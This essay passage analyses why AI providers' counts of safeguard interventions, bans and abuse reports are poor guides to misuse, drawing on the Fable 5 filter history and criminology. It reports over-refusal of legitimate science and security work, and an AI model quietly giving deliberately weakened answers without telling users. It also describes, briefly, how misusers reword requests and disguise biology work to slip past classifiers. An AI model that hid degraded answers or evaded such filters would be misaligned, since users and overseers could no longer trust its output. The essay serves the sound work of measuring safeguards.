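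The same identity also gives a ceiling on prevalence. Caught misuse cannot exceed all interventions, so prevalence cannot exceed the intervention rate divided by the sensitivity. In the example, that is 1.079 percent divided by 0.8, or about 1.35 percent. A reader who knew both the precision and the sensitivity could calculate the prevalence, but someone with only the two bounds would know only that the million sessions contained between 800 and about 13,500 cases of misuse.

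A reader can calculate a ceiling from a lower bound on the filter's sensitivity, without knowing the exact value. If the filter may catch as little as 20 percent of misuse, the ceiling rises to 5.4 percent. If nobody knows whether the filter catches any of a certain kind of misuse, there is no ceiling for that kind, so an intervention rate near zero doesn't show that it is rare.

The sensitivity must also refer to the same unit as the intervention rate. A filter that catches 30 percent of harmful requests would flag about 97 percent of sessions containing ten of them, if each request has an independent chance of being caught. Under the same assumption, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent per request becomes about 1 percent per ten-request session. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI agents that carry out transactions, acknowledges a mismatch of this kind in its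 own correction, which turns a reported defect rate of 10 percent into an estimated true rate of 29 to 56 percent. The correction needs the checker's sensitivity per turn of the conversation, but the study measured it per type of defect, so it presents the result only as an illustration of the rough size of the undercount.

Anthropic's ban page supplies neither bound for misuse, since it gives no precision, sensitivity or total number of accounts.

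### False positives depend on who is asking

The rate at which a filter stops legitimate users is an average over very different people, from holiday planners who may never trigger it to virologists who may trigger it every day. Independent firms ran standard tests on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, with its filters switched on, and the results show how large these differences can be.

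Anthropic's classifiers screened each request to Fable 5 for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They blocked flagged requests or passed them to a weaker model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing firm, reports that Anthropic said switches to the weaker model happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. The firm recorded switches in about 8 percent of its own test tasks, mostly on science questions.

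Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a results page from another testing firm, describes a high rate of refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives Vals AI's scores for the model on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent when a weaker model replaced its blocked answers, and 55.56 percent when every refusal counted as a failure. Counting a refusal as a failure lowers the score only if the weaker model answered that question correctly, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6 percent of the questions.

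The testers weren't trying to harm anyone. If the filters caused essentially all of these refusals, 37.6 percent is a minimum false positive rate for exam questions of this kind. Across all of Claude's sessions the rate could hardly have been above 5 percent, since mistaken interventions are only a part of all interventions. (One figure counts questions and the other counts sessions, but that seems unlikely to account for such a large gap.)

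According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because help with a biological weapon could be catastrophic and the alternative was to delay the launch for weeks or months.

When a filter's false positive rate differs between groups of customers, a change in the mix of customers can look like a change in misuse. Suppose biologists account for 2 percent of a provider's legitimate sessions, and the filter stops 40 percent of those sessions and 0.2 percent of other legitimate sessions. The overall false positive rate is then about 1 percent, as in the example of a million sessions. If a few universities sign up and biologists grow to 3 percent of legitimate sessions, the intervention rate rises by more than a third, whereas doubling misuse in that example raised it by only 7 percent.

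The differences persisted in Fable 5.1, which came out in September 2026. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that a weaker model had to help on 195 of 262 tasks in one benchmark, SRE Bench, but on only 23 of 267 in a test of command-line work. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, reports on 10,552 test runs in *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*. The model answered only 7 of 100 tasks on a drug-development benchmark. It almost always refused work on pathogens and never refused work on model organisms such as zebrafish.

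Refusal rates varied even with the software around the model. On one of LatchBio's benchmarks, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3 percent of the time through one agent program and 16.8 percent through another. Some of these refusals may have come from the model itself rather than a filter. LatchBio suspects that the input classifier caused the refusals in the biosecurity tests, because most of them were nearly instant. In the other tests, however, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis.

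Anthropic's help page on blocked requests nevertheless lists biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Both findings can be true if Anthropic and LatchBio count different things as mistakes. Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its scope, and it deliberately keeps professional work in virology and drug design within that scope. Blocking a vaccine researcher can therefore be correct by Anthropic's standard, even though it is a false positive under the definition of misuse used here, which depends on purpose. Because a precision figure based on Anthropic's definition would include such blocks among the correct interventions, it would not give a lower bound on misuse.

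### A correction that allows for these problems

Correcting for detection errors in a trustworthy way takes a lot of work. For example, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran detectors on about 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 to estimate what share contain text that AI wrote or edited. They then had to correct for the detectors' mistakes.

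To measure false positives, the researchers ran their main detector on web pages collected before 2022. Language models had produced very little of the web's text by then, so nearly every flag could be treated as an error. They had set the detector's threshold to give a false positive rate of 1 percent on human-written test texts, but the rate on the old web pages was 4.5 percent for English-only pages and 28.5 percent for bilingual pages. As a check, they ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the main detector had flagged.

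Nobody had labelled the AI-written pages on the real web, so the researchers had no comparable way to measure sensitivity and relied on several collections of known AI text instead. The detector's developers had trained it on material closely related to one of these collections. When the researchers excluded that collection, measured sensitivity for fully AI-generated English text fell from 89.9 to 72.5 percent. Including it would have led them to understate the amount of AI text by about a fifth.

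A second detector did even worse outside the laboratory. It had caught 73 percent of the AI text in one collection, but the statistical model's estimates suggested that it was hardly better than guessing on real web pages.

Visokay and colleagues combined all this in a model that estimates error rates separately for different kinds of pages and carries the uncertainty into the final estimate. They estimate that about 24 percent of pages contained AI text in August 2026 (interval 22.9 to 24.4 percent). The raw share of flagged pages was well above the corrected estimate even in the years before ChatGPT.

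That interval is narrow partly because the researchers had to assume in advance how large a shift in the detectors' sensitivity was plausible. They allowed the detectors' error rates to shift once after 2021, and they acknowledge that the data alone can't distinguish a more sensitive detector from a web with more AI text. A provider tracking misuse over time faces the same problem.

The provider has never had a period when its customers were certainly harmless, so it can't use one to measure its filter's false positive rate. It could instead use its own staff, or hospitals and laboratories whose identity it has checked, as controls. These people are unlikely to be misusing the system, but they ask for different things from everyone else, and the Fable 5 tests show that a false positive rate measured in one group can be badly wrong for another.

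### What appeals reveal

Successful appeals are the only regular evidence Anthropic publishes about mistaken bans. The totals in the next table come from Anthropic's current web page and archived copies with the figures for late 2025, early 2025 and late 2024. The percentages are calculated from those totals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Overturned, share of appeals | Overturned, share of bans |
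|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Neither percentage is the false positive rate, which is the share of all legitimate accounts that Anthropic banned. If Anthropic had 50 million legitimate accounts, for example, 42,000 wrongful bans would be a false positive rate of 0.08 percent. The share of bans that were overturned is closer to a measure of precision, because it describes how often a ban was a mistake.

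Appeals are a poor measure of precision too, because about 96 or 97 percent of banned accounts never led to one. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells users to log in with the banned account and fill out a form. People who depend on Claude for work will probably do that, but someone who has only tried it twice may just switch to another chatbot. If only one in ten wrongly banned users appealed, and Anthropic reversed every one of those bans, the number of wrongful bans would be 420,000, or 3.7 percent of the total. If one in 50 appealed, it would be 2.1 million, or 18 percent.

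Applying the 10.6 percent to all bans gives about 1.2 million mistaken bans, but the people who appeal aren't typical either. Innocent users have more reason to appeal than a spammer with 5,000 accounts, which would make 10.6 percent too high for bans in general. But appealing takes a fraudster very little effort, and many hopeless appeals would lower the percentage.

An overturned ban does not necessarily mean that a filter mistook legitimate use for misuse, since Anthropic also bans accounts for other reasons. It might reinstate a traveller who proves where they live, or give a second chance to someone who did break a rule. The appeal figures also cover only bans, not the cases where Fable 5 passed scientists' questions to a weaker model.

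The trend in overturned bans is more informative than the level. Between late 2025 and early 2026, overturned bans rose about 25-fold, far faster than bans or appeals. If reviewers kept to the same standard, a new or expanded kind of enforcement was probably making more mistakes. If they became more lenient, the bans may have been no worse than before.

### Sensitivity against people who adapt

Developers usually measure sensitivity on harmful requests written in advance. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, for example, found that OpenAI's model refused 66 percent of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99 percent of safe ones. Putting 66 percent and 1 percent straight into the Rogan–Gladen formula could give a misleading estimate of prevalence, because the mix of easy and hard cases in a fixed set of prompts may not match the mix that real misusers send.

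Tuzhykov's results show that a filter's sensitivity depends heavily on the mix of messages, even when nobody is trying to evade it. The filter caught 93.6 percent of the harmful messages that Claude had written for the test, but only 19 of 28, or 67.9 percent, of those from a model that had contributed little else to the test set. It also caught 95.1 percent of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6 percent of reports from bystanders. The group of 28 is too small for its exact figure to mean much, but the lower catch rate suggests that the headline sensitivity was too high.

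People trying to get past a filter can learn from each block and try another wording. If each attempt has an independent 80 percent chance of being caught, someone who makes five attempts has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one through. Once they find a wording that works, they can reuse it and share it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* notes that adversaries typically find new attacks against defences that used to work, and Anthropic describes sophisticated actors who disguise dangerous biology as ordinary research. The people best at evading the filter may also be the ones capable of the most harm, in which case the filter would be least sensitive to the most dangerous misuse.

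A fixed test set won't show that a new disguise has lowered the filter's sensitivity. In the example of a million sessions, suppose misuse doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 sessions while a new disguise spreads and cuts the filter's real sensitivity from 80 to 20 percent. The filter now catches 400 misuse sessions instead of 800, and total interventions fall by about 4 percent, from 10,790 to 10,380, even though misuse has doubled.

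The ceiling on prevalence can fail for the same reason, and more easily with a precise filter. Suppose the false positive rate in that last case were only 0.001 percent. The intervention rate would be about 0.04 percent, and a provider that still assumed 80 percent sensitivity would calculate a ceiling of 0.05 percent, a quarter of the true prevalence. The provider would need to see misuse that the filter had missed to learn that the 80 percent figure was out of date, for instance through a police tip or a review of a sample of unflagged sessions.

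## When the filter changes and misuse does not

Providers also change their filters, sometimes several times in one summer. Each change alters the sensitivity and the false positive rate, so interventions can rise or fall sharply even when customers' behavior stays the same.

Suppose a provider handles a million sessions every month, and 1,000 of them are misuse. In the first month it runs a very cautious filter, with a sensitivity of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 4 percent, which intervenes in 40,910 sessions. Customers complain, so the provider raises the threshold, which lowers sensitivity to 90 percent and the false positive rate to 1 percent. In the second month the filter intervenes in 10,890 sessions, 73 percent fewer, although the amount of misuse has not changed. Interventions would still have fallen by 71 percent if misuse had doubled.

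### Fable 5's safety margin

Claude Fable 5 went through changes of this kind between June and September 2026, and Anthropic described them in unusual detail. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless, because this makes it less likely that a harmful one gets through. Anthropic calls this band of requests the "safety margin", and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

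In a later post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. "Prohibited use" covers ransomware and other malware. "High-risk dual use" covers work such as penetration testing, in which an organisation hires people to break into its own systems. "Low-risk dual use" includes scanning publicly accessible systems, and "benign use" includes debugging. Anthropic wanted the classifiers to stop all prohibited and high-risk requests. As part of the margin, they also stopped a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones. A count of cybersecurity interventions therefore combines all four categories, and a wider margin adds more low-risk and benign requests to it.

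Anthropic's figures for the summer measure four different things.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch with a wide margin | under 5% | Share of sessions in which a safeguard triggered, on any topic |
| 1 July | New cybersecurity classifier | over 99% | Share of attempts at one known bypass that the classifier blocks |
| 7 August | Retrained biology classifier | about 85% fewer | Biology-related switches to a weaker model, in Anthropic's testing |
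| 1 September | Fable 5.1, with new cybersecurity rules | about 60% fewer | Cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool |

The June figure comes from the launch post, where Anthropic also cites "early data" showing that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no switch to a weaker model. The sessions were presumably those of testers and early customers, since the public got the model that same day. The figure is only an upper limit, so the true rate could have been 1 percent or 4.9 percent. Security researchers quickly ran into the filter's safety margin. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who complained that the model "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related".

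That count may not have included some interventions. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in The Batch, reports that Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about building advanced AI, without telling users. After an outcry, Anthropic had the system refuse such requests or pass them openly to a weaker model. The same request from the same person would then have triggered a visible intervention instead of a hidden one.

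The public had Fable 5 for three days before a US government order led Anthropic to suspend it. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, and considered the behaviour routine defensive work. It nevertheless trained a classifier to block the technique before the model returned on 1 July. Anthropic acknowledged that this classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not estimate how many. The classifier catches 99 percent of uses of that one technique, but this figure doesn't show how much interventions rose.

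Some users mistook the stricter filter for a worse model. The developer paddo (2026) recalls in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that people insisted Fable 5 had come back "dumber", until outside testers found that the model was the same and a classifier was routing the hardest tasks to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

In August, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier on rewritten rules that describe harmless uses in detail. Users had reported that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped partway through a task (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The 85 percent cut appears to come from comparing the old and new classifiers in Anthropic's own tests, so it describes the filter and is no evidence about whether biological misuse rose or fell. The drop may have been smaller among real users, because people who had given up asking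 Fable 5 about biology could now return.

For the September release, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports 85 percent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. The 85 percent figure almost certainly refers to the August cut, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the model has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. A reader who counted it as a second cut would wrongly calculate a fall of nearly 98 percent since June.

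The 60 percent can't be combined with the June figure either. If a typical affected session used to have five interventions and now has two, interventions per session have fallen by 60 percent, but the share of sessions with at least one hasn't changed.

Part of the September cut probably reflects a change in what Anthropic allows. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Anthropic regards as mainly defensive work, but still blocks them from doing so in compiled programs, which attackers do more often. Because what counts as misuse depends on what a provider prohibits, relaxing the rules can lower its prevalence even if no one behaves differently.

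Anthropic's tests suggest that most of the interventions that disappeared had affected legitimate work. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged all or nearly all of the harmful cybersecurity examples, while blocking significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's did. Test examples are a limited guide to what real attackers send, but the drop in interventions can be explained without a fall in misuse. Many mistaken interventions remained. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and paddo points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

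If Anthropic publishes a single total of these switches for the second half of 2026, that total will count switches made under July's stricter cybersecurity classifier, two versions of the biology classifier and two sets of cybersecurity rules.

### Child-safety reports at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's reports of apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC form a longer series. The 2024 figures come from Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a digest of a WIRED article, and the later figures come from OpenAI's publications.

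| First half of | Reports | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

Between 2024 and 2025 the number of reports rose 79-fold, but the number of pieces of content rose only 23-fold, because OpenAI went from including between three and four pieces in each report to about one. If it had kept the 2024 ratio, it would have filed roughly 22,000 reports in early 2025 about the same content.

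In the WIRED article, OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila attributes the increase to the product's growing popularity, new features that let users upload images, and investments towards the end of 2024 in the capacity to review and act on reports. WIRED also reports that ChatGPT had four times as many weekly users in August 2025 as a year before. Dividing the 23-fold rise by four leaves roughly a sixfold rise in reported content per user.

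The extra review capacity arrived between the two periods and would have produced more reports from the same conduct. The effect of image uploads is harder to classify. Someone who could not upload an abuse image to ChatGPT in early 2024 could do so later, and that upload would be new misuse of ChatGPT even if the person had possessed the image all along. OpenAI's explanation could hold whether or not the average user became more likely to offend.

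The rise of 69 percent from 2025 to 2026 is easier to interpret, because reports and pieces of content grew together. It still combines growth in use, any change in detection and any change in misuse, and OpenAI's transparency page doesn't separate them. The number of reports also isn't the number of offenders, because OpenAI can file several reports about the same user or image and includes supplementary reports that add information on serious cases.

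Anthropic used to find this material by hash matching alone. It has since added a classifier, whose reports it lists separately in its figures for early 2026. Readers can remove the classifier's effect by comparing only the 12,614 hash-matching reports with earlier periods, though the earlier figures count pieces of content rather than reports, which complicates the comparison. Hash matching also changes over time because the lists of known images keep growing. An image that went undetected in 2024 may match in 2026 because someone catalogued it in between.

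### The constant ratio

The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet recognised this problem in the 1830s while studying French court records. The courts knew about only some crimes, and Quetelet expected the total to remain unknown. He concluded that crime statistics would be useless unless known offences stood in a nearly constant ratio to all offences. He thought this ratio would depend on how serious an offence was, how well offenders hid and how actively the authorities pursued them. If those causes stayed the same from year to year, the ratio would too, and a rise in recorded crime would indicate a rise in crime.

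Anyone who reads a trend in interventions as a trend in misuse assumes, usually without stating it, that the ratio between the two stays constant, as Quetelet assumed of recorded and actual crime. In the example of a million sessions, that ratio fell from about 41 interventions per case of misuse in the first month to 11 in the second. Quetelet could at least argue that French courts changed slowly, whereas Anthropic retrained its biology classifier over several weeks and then replaced the old one.

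The sociologists John Kitsuse and Aaron Cicourel rejected the assumption altogether in *A Note on the Uses of Official Statistics* (1963). They held that the people who define, classify and record certain behaviour as deviant produce the official rate of deviance. On this view, researchers should use the rates to study the organisations that compile them, instead of treating the rates as flawed measures of behaviour. If one town records three times as much juvenile delinquency as its neighbour, the difference is a reason to study how each town's police and courts handle teenagers.

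The history of Fable 5 fits this view well. Anthropic tightened its cybersecurity filter after the government intervened, and loosened its filters after customers objected. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) lists safeguards, price and data retention among the areas of customer feedback that the release addresses. Axios quotes Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, as saying that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. A chart of Fable 5's interventions from June to September would be a reasonable record of this pressure from the government and customers.

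Other criminologists think Kitsuse and Cicourel went too far, since police records also depend on the crimes people commit. A force can't normally record thousands of burglaries in a town where none happen. Walter Gove, Michael Hughes and Michael Geerken compared US police figures with victim surveys in a 1985 article, *Are Uniform Crime Reports a Valid Indicator of the Index Crimes?* They concluded that the police figures are valid, with minor qualifications, at least for crimes that both citizens and police regard as serious. In 1931, Thorsten Sellin had argued that a crime rate becomes less useful as an index the further the authorities' procedures take it from the crime itself. By that rule, crimes known to the police are a better guide than arrests, which are better than prison sentences.

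How much a filter's count tells us about misuse depends on what it counts. Hash matching involves little judgement, so if matches against a fixed list of images rose while the volume of uploads stayed steady, that would be fair evidence that people were uploading more of those images. But whether a question about viruses falls inside the safety margin depends mostly on where Anthropic sets that margin, so the count of such questions can change even when misuse does not.

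Sellin's rule needs adjusting for classifier flags. A flag is closer to the user's conduct than a ban is, since staff decisions, appeals and rules about repeat violations come between the two. But flags are false alarms far more often than most crime reports are, because people who report a burglary have usually been burgled. A count of flags that staff have confirmed would probably be a better index than a count of all flags or of bans.

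### More police, more recorded crime

Hiring more police officers can increase the number of crimes reported, because victims may be more willing to report crimes they expect the police to solve, and officers have more time to write reports. In *The Relationship Between Crime Reporting and Police* (1998), Steven Levitt estimated this effect using three data sets, which each had their own weaknesses but gave similar answers. Each additional officer was associated with roughly five more serious crimes in the official figures that would previously have gone unreported.

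Levitt considered this a fairly small bias. If a city with 1,000 officers and 30,000 recorded crimes a year hired another 100 officers, it would record about 500 more crimes because of it, or 1.7 percent. That is still enough to reverse a conclusion. If the new officers also prevented 400 crimes that would have been recorded, recorded crime would rise by 100 even though actual crime fell.

Ben Vollaard and Joseph Hamed found a case in which the bias did hide a real effect. Earlier studies had often found that more police reduced property crime but had little effect on violence. In *Why the Police Have an Effect on Violent Crime After All* (2012), they compared police records for England and Wales with the British Crime Survey, which asked people about crimes they had experienced, including those they had not reported. In the survey data, areas that gained officers had less violence. The effect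 disappeared in the police records because larger forces also recorded a larger share of the violence. Officers have more discretion over whether to record an assault outside a pub than a stolen car, which the owner has to report to claim on the insurance.

The bias in AI figures could easily be much larger than the one Levitt measured. A police force seldom grows by a tenth in a year, while an AI provider can change a filter for all its customers in a day. Police also learn of most crimes from victims, so even a poorly staffed force hears about many of them. Most victims of AI misuse can't report it to the provider because they don't know which model, if any, wrote the fraudulent email, so the provider relies much more on its own detection.

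The direction of the bias also matters to anyone judging a safeguard by its interventions. A new classifier that deterred a third of misusers and doubled the share of the remaining misusers who were caught would raise the number caught by a third. Someone who treated that number as a measure of misuse would conclude that the classifier had increased misuse.

### Reporting to stay out of trouble

Legal penalties can also change the number of reports. Banks have to tell the authorities about transactions that look like money laundering, and can be fined if they don't. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts modelled what happens when those fines become very large. A bank can't be sure which transactions are criminal, and it loses little by filing an unnecessary report, so it protects itself by reporting weaker and weaker suspicions. Investigators can't examine every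 report, so they miss serious cases among the weak ones. If a bank reported every transaction, investigators would learn nothing about which ones it found suspicious.

Takáts argued that US experience in the early 2000s fitted this model, because larger fines brought many more reports without a matching increase in prosecutions. Fraud researchers call such reporting defensive filing. Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report.

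AI companies have a similar incentive when they report to NCMEC, though a weaker one. The REPORT Act, which widened the reporting duty in 2024, also raised the maximum fine for a first failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000 for the largest services. The fine applies only to companies that fail knowingly and wilfully, so an honest mistake should not lead to one. Still, a compliance officer who is unsure about an image has a reason to report it. Amazon's deliberately broad scans of its training data show that a cautious company can generate many reports, although the fine may not have been its motive.

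Anthropic's response to the June order resembles defensive filing, with blocks in place of reports. Anthropic said the bypass had exposed no capabilities that weaker models lacked, yet it blocked the technique and accepted more mistaken interventions on ordinary programming. That may have been a sensible tradeoff to get the model back to customers, but it also increased interventions for reasons unrelated to how many people were misusing Fable 5.

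### How to make a trend readable

A provider can separate changes in its filter from changes in use by running the old and new filters on the same traffic. Suppose a provider replaces a strict filter with a looser one between June and September, and tests both filters on random samples of sessions from each month.

| | June sessions | September sessions |
|---|---|---|
| June filter | 4.0% | 4.4% |
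| September filter | 1.0% | 1.2% |

The provider would normally publish 4.0 percent for June and 1.2 percent for September, a fall of 70 percent. Yet both filters intervene more often on the September sessions than on the June sessions, the June filter by 10 percent and the September filter by 20 percent, so the change of filter accounts for the whole published fall. Staff would still have to review some of the interventions to learn whether the rise came from misuse or from something else, such as a new group of biologists.

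For the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic took a sample of cybersecurity traffic from two older models, used an AI grader to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and compared how often the filters of four models blocked them. Testing the filters on the same traffic is the right way to find out whether a new filter makes fewer mistakes. To learn whether misuse is growing, Anthropic would have to run the same filter on traffic from different months.

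Anthropic keeps traffic from its most powerful models for 30 days and then deletes it in almost all cases, so the June sessions would be gone by September. Anthropic could avoid this problem by keeping the June filter and running it on samples of new sessions without letting it block anything.

A new model also makes the old filter harder to reuse. The first stage of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter is a probe that reads the model's internal activity, and a probe built for one model won't generally work on another. To apply Fable 5's complete filter to Fable 5.1's customers, Anthropic would have to replay their sessions through Fable 5. A simpler classifier that reads only text would be easier to keep unchanged across models, even if it were less accurate than the one that does the blocking.

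A frozen filter also becomes less effective as misusers learn to avoid it and new kinds of misuse appear that it wasn't designed to catch, so misuse may rise even if the intervention rate stays flat. The provider would eventually need to replace the filter, running the old and new versions together for a month or two and publishing both counts. The Home Office did much the same with its old and new counting rules in 1998. In the example, both filters ran in September, and the June filter intervened 3.7 times as often as the new one. If the new filter intervenes in 1.5 percent of October sessions, the old one would have intervened in about 5.5 percent, assuming the ratio stayed the same.

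The easiest improvement is to publish, alongside the figures, a dated list of changes to the filters, thresholds, rules, products included and unit of counting. Anthropic's posts about Fable 5 nearly do this for one model, giving the date of each change and the sizes of the August and September cuts. In its child-safety report for early 2025, OpenAI explains how it counts reports and content but doesn't mention the extra review capacity it had added a few months earlier. The public learned about the added capacity from a spokesperson's statement to a journalist.

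## Whose use the counts leave out

Even an unchanging filter screens only the requests that reach it. Someone planning a fraud can use a model that no provider monitors, and a provider can screen a request without keeping a copy for later review. Investigators study only a small part of what filters flag, and publish even less. The cases that drop out at each step may differ systematically from those that remain (a selection effect).

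These effects can work in opposite directions. The next table describes 1,000 imaginary people who use AI to write malware. The experts among them more often run a model on their own computers, but investigators find the experts' accounts more interesting.

| | Novices | Experts | Experts' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI to write malware | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Use a monitored service | 800 | 40 | 5% |
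| Leave records the provider can review | 750 | 20 | 3% |
| Appear in a published study | 15 | 10 | 40% |

Readers of the study would overestimate how common experts are by a factor of four, while someone using the provider's records would underestimate it by a factor of more than three.

### Use that no provider monitors

Many developers release models for anyone to download. People who run one on their own computers send no requests to the developer, so nobody can screen or count what they ask. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon's cloud service stores flagged requests to OpenAI's models for up to 30 days, but exempts gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI also lets people download. The exemption probably matters little, since anyone who wanted to misuse these two models could run them on their own computer.

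Some people choose a downloaded model to save money and others to avoid filters. Either way, their use is missing from both the numerator and the denominator of an intervention rate. Even if Anthropic's figures measured misuse of Claude perfectly, the total amount of AI misuse would still be unknown.

### Requests without a record

How much the provider of a monitored service can check depends on the customer's contract. The next table gives the main terms in late 2026, from OpenAI's data policy for developers, Anthropic's page on zero data retention, and Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which sets rules for Fable and Mythos.

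| Route to the model | Content the provider keeps | Who can review a flag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's developer service, standard terms | Up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| The same service, zero retention | None, except images flagged as possible child abuse | Mainly the customer |
| Other Claude models, zero retention | None, unless the law or fighting misuse requires it | Mainly the customer |
| Fable and Mythos, standard terms | At least 30 days | Anthropic |
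| Fable, temporary zero retention | None | Mainly the customer |

Filters still run on requests that the provider doesn't keep. Anthropic, for example, keeps the classifier's results, so it can count flags. But its staff usually can't reread the conversation to check whether a flag was correct, and they can't search unflagged conversations for misuse that the filter missed.

The missing records are concentrated in certain places. For example, OpenAI customers who want their data stored in Britain or Japan must first get approval for terms that keep their content out of the standard abuse logs. If OpenAI's reviewers confirmed less misuse among those customers than among American ones, the missing logs alone might explain the difference. The exception for child abuse images also makes coverage uneven across types of misuse, because OpenAI's child-safety reports can include traffic that a count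 of confirmed fraud cases would leave out.

In June 2026, Anthropic tried to close part of this gap by requiring customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of data retention, even if they had zero retention for other models (Anthropic, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*). It argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the rule led Microsoft and other companies to restrict internal use of the models.

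Anthropic made a concession in September with *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which outlines a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Automated flags go to the customer's staff, and Anthropic's employees don't have to review them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar arrangement in which OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert but never sees the content.

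If a bank's security team follows up one of these flags and finds an employee forging loan documents with Claude, the bank may dismiss the employee without Anthropic banning any account. Neither company said in its announcement whether it will count such alerts in its published figures.

Employees of banks and hospitals probably misuse AI less often than people with anonymous free accounts do. If so, leaving them out of the counts makes misuse look more common than it is across all customers. But their traffic still includes some misuse. Anthropic reports that some attackers have used credentials stolen from enterprise customers, and that this is hard to detect without monitoring.

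Many businesses also reach Claude through another company's cloud. When the rules require requests to be retained, those sent through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform stay with Amazon or Google. It is unclear whether a customer that Amazon cuts off would appear in Anthropic's total of banned accounts.

Providers also loosen the filters for people they trust. Axios describes Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser filters, as available only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved defenders do work that the company's filters would otherwise block.

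Vetting users can lower an intervention count without any change in misuse. Suppose a filter intervenes 10,000 times a month, and 4,000 of those interventions block legitimate work by penetration testers. Once the provider verifies and exempts the testers, interventions fall by 40 percent. A dishonest employee at an approved firm would also be less likely to trigger the filter.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

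In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic investigators Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

They recorded 13,873 actions. An "action" seems to mean one technique used by one account, because accounts averaged 16.7 actions each and the median account used 16 different techniques. On that reading, someone who wrote 50 pieces of malware would count once under malware development.

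Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67 percent) used Claude to develop malware, and 54 (6.5 percent) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised computer to others on the same network. Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second.

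The researchers chose the 832 accounts because Anthropic had enough detail about their activity to classify it, so they are not a random sample of accounts banned for cyber misuse. That would tend to favour accounts used for long technical projects over, say, one that Anthropic closed after two requests for phishing emails. Four-fifths of the accounts had misused Claude Code. Attackers may prefer it, but it may also produce the detailed records that the researchers needed to include an account.

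Some findings do not depend on how the researchers chose the accounts. If they classified the activity correctly, at least 560 banned accounts used Claude to develop malware and at least 54 used it for lateral movement. People also used Claude for all 14 broad tactics in the catalogue. The operators of a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 received the maximum risk score, though they used no more techniques than many medium-risk accounts. One such case is enough to show that a count of techniques can miss a very dangerous attacker.

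Findings about what is rare are much weaker. Some methods that real attackers commonly use, such as breaking out of the software containers that isolate programs, seldom appeared in the sample. Attackers may not need Claude's help with these methods, or the people who get that help may be better at avoiding detection.

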